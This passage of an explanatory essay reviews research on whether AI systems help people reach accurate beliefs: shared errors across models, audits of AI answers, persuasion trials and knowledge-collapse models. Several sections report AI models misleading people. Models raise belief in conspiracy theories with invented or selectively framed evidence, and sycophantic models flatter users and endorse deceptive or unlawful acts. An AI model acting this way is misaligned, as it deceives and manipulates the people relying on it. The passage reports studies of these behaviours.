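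Real models make many of the same mistakes, though not all of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Given each model's accuracy, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had made their mistakes independently. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their mistakes were independent.

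Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes, using the average correlation between the models' errors, which was 0.391:

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With that correlation, no number of models could provide more than the equivalent of 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. The nine models' unanimous answers were still right 90.9% of the time, but nine independent voters of this quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer. The answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators, and some sentences were ambiguous, so a few of the answers marked wrong may be defensible readings.

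Better models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. If that pattern holds, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes will be ones that other companies' models also make.

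Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading American and Chinese models of mid-2026. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Seventeen is a small number, and a faulty answer key could account for some of the failures. The count also includes problems on which the models gave different wrong answers. At least one model was right on nearly 95% of the problems, but this helps only people who know which model to believe. In a smaller test with 15 models, software that tried to choose the best model for each question captured almost none of the possible gain.

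It seems sensible to choose two models that are as different as possible. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this helps less than it should. If two models accept fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the fraction of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

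Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce this only to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 15% would reduce it to 6.8%. So replacing a model with a more accurate one can reduce shared errors more than replacing it with one whose errors are less correlated.

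Gorbett and colleagues measured much the same thing in 15 open-weight models from five families. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly. In the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

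The same researchers describe a way to find errors without an answer key, which is to ask a model whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If the model says yes to both, one answer is wrong, and if two models both do this, they share an error. A resident could ask whether the water is above the lead limit and, in a new conversation, whether it is below. The check misses the error if a model gets both answers wrong, because the answers are then consistent with each other.

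Getting the same answer repeatedly from one model is even weaker evidence that the answer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people ran older OpenAI models 50 times on each of a set of hard questions. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 often gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. Newer models get far more of these questions right. But a model can repeat a mistake as consistently as a correct answer, so repetition adds little to the first answer.

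### How often the answers are right

The direct way to check whether AI answers are true is to ask questions with known answers. Oumi, an AI start-up, tested Google's AI Overview summaries this way for The New York Times. It ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that OpenAI compiled. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the summaries were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved them to a newer model.

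Over the same months, the share of correct answers that a reader could not verify from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%, The Decoder reports. If 91% of answers are correct and 44% of those are verifiable, about 40% of all answers are both correct and verifiable, which is close to Oumi's own figure of 39%. Being able to check an answer hardly matters to someone who only wants the answer, but a society can't correct a wrong answer until somebody traces it to its source.

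The audit has weaknesses. Oumi sells the kind of tool it used to judge whether sources supported the answers. It had GPT-5 mark whether the answers were correct, and checked only small samples by hand. It also can't know which text Google's model read, so an unsupported statement may have come from a page that the summary didn't cite. Google objects that people rarely search for such things and that the answer key contains errors. Estimates of how many statements are unsupported also vary a good deal between studies. Oumi puts the figure at a third of all claims in the summaries. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes work by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis that puts it at about 11%. The accuracy figure is probably sounder, since marking a short answer against a key leaves less room for judgement.

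The Decoder points out that Oumi did not test whether ordinary search results would have been better. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026), an article for the US broadcaster NPR, reports a smaller test that did make this comparison, by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. NewsGuard's researchers wrote 30 questions, each of which assumed a false story spread by China, Iran or Russia between December 2025 and July 2026. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

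The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel reports that they left it unchallenged in 12 of 180 responses (7%), while search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%). The search engines had the easier test, because a page of results failed only if its relevant links gave nothing but false information. On a page that passed, the reader would still have had to choose an accurate link. AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links below them. Google's summaries were mostly right, but Bing's, which appeared for fewer than half the questions, mostly failed. Thirty questions are too few to rank products, but the gap between chatbots and summaries suggests that accuracy depends heavily on which AI system a person uses.

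Chatbots are better at rejecting false stories that somebody has already refuted. In another study Abu-Fadel describes, by Morgan Wack and other researchers, models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to refute, which would explain some of the difference. But the result also fits the way chatbots handle recent events. They search the web, and a model that finds only the false version of a story has little to correct it with.

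The main baseline for ordinary news questions is a study that the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. It found significant issues in 45% of AI assistants' responses, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The most common issue was sourcing, with problems in 31% of responses. A response can cite the wrong article for a true statement, so the 45% is not a rate of false answers.

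### Questions with no answer key

All these audits needed somebody who already knew the answer. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof even when nobody knew the answer beforehand. People or AI systems can write the proof in a programming language called Lean, and a program then checks every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but after that, how persuasive the proof sounds doesn't affect whether it passes.

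On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and the next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers included code for checking their proofs. In November OpenAI claimed that one of its models had proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, a measure of how fast computers can multiply large tables of numbers, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2 (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026).

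This is the best current example of AI bringing people to agree on something true. A chatbot that repeated expert opinion would have answered 2, as would a panel of five such chatbots. Once a computer has checked the proof, specialists have good reason to accept it, regardless of what they believed before or how many other models agree.

Developers can also use this kind of checking in training. A model can attempt a problem thousands of times while a program marks each attempt, and the developer can reinforce what worked. No program can mark an answer about whether a town would benefit more from new pipes or a clinic. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones.

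Wei Dai, a computer scientist, described the same gap from a user's side in a comment on Forethought's article. Dai wrote that he can't give an AI system a paper from an unfamiliar field, ask whether its conclusions are reasonable, and trust the reply. He has seen little or no improvement in this, while AI has become much better at mathematics and programming. On the current path, he expects AI to speed up fields where feedback is quick and easy to get, including manipulating people, because a developer can quickly measure whether users liked an answer. He expects slower progress in philosophy, long-term strategy and much of economics. Another commenter replied that models are weak mainly at monitoring their own thinking, and that developers have several ways to improve this.

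Dai's evidence is personal experience, and better evidence will be hard to get. A reliable test of whether a model can judge an unfamiliar paper would be close to an answer key, which developers could train on. Until such a test exists, a model could get much better at judging papers, or only at sounding right, and no one could prove which. People are likely to compare several chatbots in these cases, but they can't tell whether the chatbots agree because they are right or because they were trained in similar ways.

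### Forecasts, where the answer comes later

Forecasting lies between these extremes. Anyone can check a forecast that the town will replace its pipes by June, but only once June comes. Forecasters usually score themselves with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave the replacement an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

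A forecast also avoids the weakness in Page's hydroxychloroquine test, where a chatbot could look up the settled answer, because the outcome of a forecast isn't known yet.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, its ongoing forecasting contest, in which lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, averaged 0.081, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute's straight-line projection was that models would catch up in late 2026, so the order may have changed.

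Scores like these could give politicians something Shulman thought they lacked, a way to tell who the good forecasters are. A government could then choose an AI adviser by its record instead of its eloquence. A model can collect hundreds of scores on questions that close within a month, but a forecast of what a new law will do over ten years takes ten years to score, and by then nobody will be using that model. A good record on short-term questions is some reason to trust a model's long-term forecasts, though the skills may differ. Like any other vote, an average of several models' forecasts doesn't correct an error they all share, such as underestimating a new virus.

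### Where convergence on truth holds now

The claim that AI brings people to the same true answer is strongest for mathematics that a computer has checked. It also holds fairly well for facts that reliable sources settled some time ago. Google's summaries answered about nine in ten hard questions of that kind correctly, and they probably do better on easier ones. If five chatbots tell the resident that lead harms children, the resident can believe them, mainly because decades of medical research support the answer.

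Chatbots are less reliable on recent events. They handle many false stories better than a page of search results does, but they fail much more often when no fact-checker has covered the story yet, and several can then fail on the same story. If a resident asks about this week's lead level in the water, five chatbots may all rely on the same notice from the utility, so the resident learns more by reading the notice than by asking a sixth chatbot.

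Nobody has shown that the models tend to be right when they agree on questions that require weighing a lot of evidence, such as why crime rose. Their agreement may be a sign that they are right on some of these questions. But Piper's chatbots also agreed about the education of sons and daughters, a question of values with no established answer to check against, so agreement alone can't show when it is a sign of being right.

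## Do people who talk with AI end up with more accurate beliefs?

A correct answer improves what a society knows only if people believe it. Researchers usually test whether chatbots change beliefs by having people rate how strongly they hold a belief, talk with a chatbot for a few minutes and rate the belief again. In most of these experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to change the person's mind. Ordinary assistants aren't told to do this, so the experiments are better evidence of what AI can do to beliefs than of what it usually does.

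### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a conversation with a chatbot could weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory. Later trials found the same, and Velez and colleagues put the average effect across nine of them at 0.45 standard deviations. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested the method on very recent news, with 1,982 Americans about a week after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. In 34 cases the chatbot wrongly claimed that nobody had murdered Kirk, presumably because its training had ended before the killing.

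A chatbot that talks people out of a false belief may succeed because it is right or because it argues well. Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans to separate these explanations. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. Participants' belief in the theory started at about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. It fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when the model argued for it. The difference in size could easily be chance. The standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards, had similar effects. One participant put the chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour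 at 49% before talking with the standard model and 99% afterwards.

Truth had no advantage on average, but it did on some other measures. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. After a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, people who had been misled believed the theory less than they had at the start of the experiment. But that correction came immediately, and people whom a chatbot misleads outside an experiment may never get one.

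The advantage of truth over falsehood was largest in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people wrote a mock social media post before and after talking with the model. The share who would post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points when the model argued against it, and rose by less than 9 points when the model argued for it. If people behave the same way on real platforms, a chatbot's false claims will spread less than its corrections, even when both are equally convincing in private.

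When the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the amount it raised belief fell to 4.6 points, while the amount it lowered belief stayed at about 11. Sometimes the model started collecting accurate facts for a theory and ended up arguing against it. In other cases it misled people with true statements, by leaving out context or placing facts side by side to suggest a false conclusion. Checking each claim in such an answer separately would turn up few errors.

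The fourth experiment gave four leading models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points. Claude raised belief the most even though only 41% of its claims in favour of the theories were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's, so a model evidently doesn't need to lie constantly to mislead people. Developers can build a capable model that resists such instructions, as GPT-5.2 shows, but they don't always do so.

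### Why more persuasive models were less accurate

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), measured political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models. The model was told to persuade the participant toward an assigned side of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

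A typical conversation lasted nine minutes, and the average effect was 9.4 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Among people who had talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Personalisation added about 0.4 points. This small effect is somewhat reassuring about assistants that know their users well, but the models in the study had at most a few personal details and an explanation of the person's view, not years of private conversations.

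Post-training made more difference. Two releases of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect. The researchers also trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without help from a leading developer.

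Of the eight strategies the researchers tried, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The persuasiveness of facts and evidence probably also helps explain how models beat elite debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

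Most of the facts were true. The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. But accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When the newer GPT-4o concentrated on information, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. It made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average was 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate:

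most persuasive: 22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation

average: 5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9 inaccurate claims per conversation

So people who talked with the most persuasive version heard about seven times as many inaccurate claims and about three times as many accurate ones.

The inaccurate claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The models probably made inaccurate claims because a model that has to supply 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of good ones.

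But training can sometimes avoid the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open-weight models to imitate successful conversations, the models became about 5 percentage points more accurate and no less persuasive.

### Votes and economic facts

A companion study in *Nature* the same month tested whether chatbots could change how people planned to vote. Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans talked with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025). As Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report, three rounds of messages moved support by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. In Canada and Poland the shift averaged about 10 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with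 an AI bot shift our political beliefs?*

In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to the facts. If each side's voters relied on a chatbot like the one that argued for their side, right-wing voters would be more misinformed. The effects were much larger than those of real campaigns, which persuade hardly anyone, possibly because the participants were taking part in a study and knew the AI would try to persuade them.

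Neither study measured whether people's beliefs became more accurate, and preferring Harris to Trump is not a factual belief. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* comes closer. In that study, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT, which argued for the view most economists hold on an economic question the person had got wrong. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against the person's party reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%. A politician could therefore weaken an accurate chatbot's influence without changing anything it says, by telling supporters that it is biased against them.

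### Asking a chatbot instead of searching

Asking an AI whether the tap water is safe is more like searching the web than having a debate. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 British adults research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) with either a chatbot or a search engine. Participants rated true and false claims about all four topics before and after their research.

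Chatbot users and search engine users both came to believe true claims more and false claims less on the topics they had researched. Research improved beliefs by 0.26 on the study's statistical scale, and the difference between chatbots and search engines was 0.02, close enough to zero for the researchers to treat the methods as equivalent. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, two minutes less than search engine users. In a second trial, with 1,711 people, the researchers secretly told GPT-4o either to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Users' factual beliefs improved as much as with the ordinary chatbot.

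The models in these trials are now old, and they answered from memory instead of searching the web. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* warns that each new release could change the pattern. But other trials had similar results. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, in which people who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help and about as much as those who used Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher ran a trial before California's November 2024 referendums, giving some voters a chatbot that drew on the official voter guide and others a digital version of the guide. The chatbot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident.

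The gains can be very small. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a trial in three countries, found that talking with a chatbot improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones by 0.097 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the chatbot group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 53% of the time. A fixed text and a set of links had no clear effect on this skill, but they reduced people's willingness to share false claims about as much as the chatbot did.

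So if people just replace a search engine with a chatbot, their beliefs will probably stay about as accurate as before. Society gains more when someone asks a chatbot a question they would otherwise never have looked up, or would have relied on a stranger on social media to answer. The trials didn't compare chatbots with social media, the comparison that matters most to Matthews and Williams.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

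In the three experiments of *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 3,285 people discussed one of four political topics with a chatbot that agreed with them or one that challenged them. They consistently preferred the agreeable one, which casts doubt on what optimists also assume, that people will choose honest chatbots. Brief conversations with the agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable one made them less so. People also thought the agreeable chatbot was unbiased and the disagreeable one was highly biased.

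This counts against Shulman's hope that most people would pick honest AI if they could clearly tell it from dishonest AI, because these users mistook agreement for fairness. But the experiments compared flattery with open disagreement, and an honest assistant needn't be disagreeable. People in the experiments enjoyed the agreeable chatbot because it validated them, and became more extreme because it gave them one-sided facts. So a developer could in principle keep the warmth and supply facts from both sides.

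People like agreement on personal matters too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) studied advice about conflicts between people. Participants rated flattering answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. The published version reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including some that involved deception or breaking the law. So ordinary models flatter people without being told to, and a company that trains its model on user ratings has a reason to leave the flattery in.

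Users don't always prefer the chatbot that sides with them. In the first two experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants found the model that argued for a conspiracy theory they half believed more informative and less adversarial. But across all four experiments pooled together, counting only the conversations in which the model did as instructed, participants rated the model that argued against the theory slightly higher.

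A chatbot can also give someone false confidence without saying anything untrue. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) asked people to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers with a chatbot's help. Suppose the rule is "any three rising numbers" but the user guesses "even numbers that rise by two". If the chatbot offers 10, 12, 14 and then 20, 22, 24, both sequences follow the real rule but also fit the wrong guess.

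A user who thinks the examples are random will take them as evidence. Suppose the user believes that only one random example in five would fit the guess if the broader rule were true. Each example that fits then makes the guess five times as likely relative to the broader rule:

odds after three examples = 1 × 5³ = 125 to 1

The user started out undecided and is now more than 99% sure of a wrong answer. The user reasoned soundly but wrongly assumed that the chatbot's examples were evidence about the rule. The chatbot picked them to suit the user's guess and would have picked the same ones whichever rule was true. In the experiment, an unmodified chatbot had the same effect as one instructed to confirm the user's guess. People who were shown random examples of the true rule saw sequences that contradicted their guesses.

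Flattery did no harm in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, perhaps because they asked about specific claims with known answers. Even a chatbot that supports someone's general view of immigration may report the official figures correctly. In the number game and the political conversations, the chatbot had more freedom to choose which facts to mention. Flattery is therefore probably more harmful when people explore an idea than when they look up a fact.

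### Does AI moderate people's opinions?

The Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey responses to test how leading chatbots affect political conversations (*Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, 28 March 2026). He found that all of them nudged people away from extreme positions. Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek guided them towards the centre-left. The chatbots also almost never agreed that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism.

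The users in these conversations were language models, not people. James Rosen-Birch, a writer and organisational scientist, described the method in a critical reply published by UnHerd (2026) on 5 April. Burn-Murdoch told half of the models what to believe, based on the survey. After each conversation, he calculated the user's new opinion as a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the old opinion and 20% on the chatbot's answer.

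Suppose a user at +9 on a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right) talks with a chatbot that answers +2. Under this formula, the user ends up at +7.6. If the chatbot flatters the user and answers +6 instead, the user still moves towards the centre, to +8.4. The formula implies that a chatbot moderates every user whose position is more extreme than its answer. Burn-Murdoch therefore measured only where the chatbots' answers lie, and the effect on people follows from the formula.

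Rosen-Birch's main objection is that the 20% weight is arbitrary. Burn-Murdoch based it on the *Science* study, which tested models instructed to persuade. In that study, people who initially disagreed moved by 15.2 points on average, so someone who started at 25 and heard arguments for a position at 100 would have moved about 20% of the way. That makes the weight reasonable for a chatbot trying to persuade someone who disagrees, but the objection holds for ordinary chatbots, which don't try to persuade. Even in the study, less than half of the effect remained after a month. A smaller weight would shrink the moderating effect without reversing it.

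His objection that many people aren't open to persuasion also holds, for the same reason. He also doubts that one model arguing with another shows how a model would affect a person. This matters less than it seems, because he says the formula uses the simulated user's initial opinion, not whether that opinion changed. The simulated users may still have asked unrealistic questions. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that looking for information, writing and working on documents make up 89.5% of what real users ask for in political conversations.

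Burn-Murdoch says the result held after he allowed for sycophancy and when the chatbots knew the user's politics, so Rosen-Birch is also wrong to accuse him of "completely ignoring" sycophancy. But the objection is partly right. The formula takes a weighted average of the user's and the chatbot's opinions, so a user at +9 who talks with a chatbot that fully agrees stays at +9, whatever the weights. Real people became more extreme after talking with an agreeable chatbot, because it gave them new one-sided facts.

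AI could moderate people's opinions without making them more accurate. If most of a town believes that its water contains 5 parts per billion of lead and one resident correctly believes it contains 20, that resident's view is the extreme one, and a chatbot that moderated it would make it less accurate. Burn-Murdoch's finding about vaccines and rigged elections is better evidence on accuracy, because the claims involved are false, but it only shows that the chatbots answer correctly. It doesn't show whether users believe them.

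### What happens over weeks

Most of these experiments involved a single conversation. Before their eight-week trial of hidden persuasion, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test with the same chatbot. They paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had told to give some users a favourable view of the subject and others a balanced one.

The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the effect was still 0.101. A slanted everyday assistant can therefore influence people who discuss the subject with it at length, although it has little effect when it only inserts remarks about the subject into other conversations.

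The field experiment can't show whether regular use of AI makes people better informed, because every participant used a chatbot. The evidence that ordinary chatbots improve factual beliefs comes mostly from sessions of well under an hour, in which researchers chose the questions. Outside a study, people choose which questions to ask and which assistant to trust, and they may prefer one that agrees with them.

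## Does reliance on AI wear down the sources it learns from?

A correct answer from a chatbot helps the person who asked, but other people may lose something. A programmer stuck on a rare bug used to ask about it on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, where the reply stayed up for anyone who later had the same problem. Now the programmer can ask an AI system in private, and no one else sees the answer. If most people do this, public sources, including the ones AI systems learn from, stop growing and slowly go out of date.

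### How accurate advice could destroy knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) turns this worry into an economic model. In the model, a good decision takes both general knowledge, which is useful to everybody, such as which kinds of pipe shed lead, and context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person's situation, such as what the pipes in their house are made of.

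The effort people put into learning about their own problems also produces knowledge that others can use. A resident who investigates the lead in their tap water might discover that a certain solder is to blame in every house built in the same decade. The resident gains mainly by fixing the tap. The discovery also helps the neighbours, but nobody pays the resident for that, so people investigate less than would be best for the town.

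Now suppose every household gets an AI adviser that knows its situation and recommends the right filter. Each household has less reason to investigate, and at first everyone is better off. But residents discover less about solder, and what the town already knows goes out of date as builders switch to new materials. The less general knowledge there is, the less a household can learn from examining its own pipes, so people investigate even less.

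Whether this ends in collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when it pays less. In the model,

effort = (payoff from a little more effort)^*ε*

where *ε* is called the elasticity of effort. If the payoff halves, effort also halves when *ε* is 1, but falls to a thirty-second when *ε* is 5. General knowledge can get stuck at zero only if *ε* is above 4.

The example of a town with little general knowledge, where people make just enough effort to maintain it, shows where the 4 comes from. That knowledge is measured by its precision, which is one divided by the average squared error. If precision falls to a quarter, the payoff from learning roughly halves, and maintaining the lower level takes only a sixteenth of the earlier effort. With an *ε* of 2, people still supply a quarter of the earlier effort, so knowledge recovers. With an *ε* of 5, they supply a thirty-second, which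 is too little, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

Above 4, the outcome also depends on how accurate the AI is. If its advice is only moderately accurate, a town keeps its general knowledge if it starts with enough and loses it otherwise. Past a certain accuracy, every town loses all of its general knowledge. Below 4, general knowledge recovers from a low point, but it settles at a lower level the more accurate the AI is. In both cases, given a mild technical condition, more accurate AI makes people better off up to a point and worse off after that. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider having a regulator add noise to AI advice. If general knowledge has run too low, the regulator would first withhold the advice entirely for a while.

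*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that nobody has measured *ε*. It also objects to claims on social media that the model proves AI will destroy human knowledge, since the model shows only what would happen under certain conditions. Effort probably responds less in some professions than in others. A medical student has to complete years of training however good the AI is, and Acemoglu and colleagues say such requirements make collapse less likely. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that including them would change its main results about stability.

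The result depends on the assumption that AI replaces people's effort but not the general knowledge that effort produces as a by-product. The adviser recommends a filter but never discovers anything about solder, and it doesn't help residents combine what they know. The losses are so severe because of a second assumption, that personal advice is worthless to someone without general knowledge. That seems too strong, since a resident can fit the recommended filter without knowing why it works. A better reason to worry is that the adviser learned about filters from people's earlier investigations, so its advice could get worse. The basic model leaves this out by holding the AI's accuracy fixed.

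### When AI leaves out rare knowledge

Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion. It represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the ends. People can do full research, which may turn up any idea, or use AI, which is cheaper but only returns ideas from the middle. Public knowledge consists of whatever people have found most recently. In the default model, making AI 20% cheaper than full research leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than if the two cost the same.

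Much of that loss comes from forgetting. Each new generation assumes that the ideas it inherits are the only ones, so AI then removes the rarest ideas from a range that is already too narrow. When Peterson removes the forgetting, rare ideas still become scarcer, but the loss doesn't grow over time.

A better AI would solve the problem in Peterson's model, because it would return rare ideas too, but it makes the problem worse in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. People also have different motives in the two models. In Peterson's, they gain from improving public knowledge, much as an inventor gains from a patent, so they have a reason to look for neglected ideas. The faster they notice that such ideas are valuable, the less knowledge they lose.

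### One adviser among ten thousand people

AI can also make a society less accurate by having too much influence, even if everyone works as hard as before. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) study people who each start with an independent, unbiased estimate and then repeatedly average it with the estimates of people they trust. Everyone ends up with the same belief, which is a weighted average of the starting estimates. Each person's weight is their influence, which is larger if influential people trust them. As the society grows, the shared belief approaches the truth only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks towards zero.

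Suppose 10,000 residents estimate the lead level, each with a typical error of 1, and all have equal influence. Their errors mostly cancel, which leaves a consensus error of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Now add an AI with an error of 0.1, ten times more accurate than any resident, and give it 30% of the influence. The consensus error becomes

√((0.3 × 0.1)² + (0.7 × 0.01)²) ≈ 0.031

Adding the AI, the town's best-informed member, makes the town's consensus three times worse. The AI improves the consensus only if its share of influence is below about 2%. If its share is 30%, the error can't fall below 0.03, however many more people join.

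But the residents' errors may not be independent. Suppose they all read the same faulty notice, so their estimates are 0.2 too low on average, while the AI has no such bias. Giving the AI 30% of the influence cuts the shared bias to 0.14.

| Situation | Error without AI | Error when AI has 30% of the influence |
|---|---|---|
| Residents err independently | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| Residents share a bias of 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.143 |
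| Residents and AI share that bias | 0.200 | 0.202 |

At this level of influence, the AI helps whenever the residents share a bias larger than about 0.04. Real crowds often have a shared bias that large, since neighbours read the same news and copy one another. The last row shows a less hopeful case, where the AI learned about the water from the same notice.

The AI in this example never changes its estimate, but real developers retrain their systems on text from people whom earlier versions have influenced. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds this feedback to the same theory. In its main example, members of a majority group listen mostly to one another, so their views already count for too much. An AI trained on everyone's opinions spreads this imbalance to the whole society, and the next version learns from the opinions that result.

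They prove that if the AI updates too quickly, essentially no way of weighting its training data improves learning across all the societies they consider. If it updates slowly enough, some weightings do. Fast updating can still help a particular society, but a developer can't be sure it will without knowing how that society's members influence one another. Separate systems for particular communities or topics, such as local newspapers, help in every society in the model because a mistake in one doesn't spread to the rest. Replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one topic.

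### What has happened to websites

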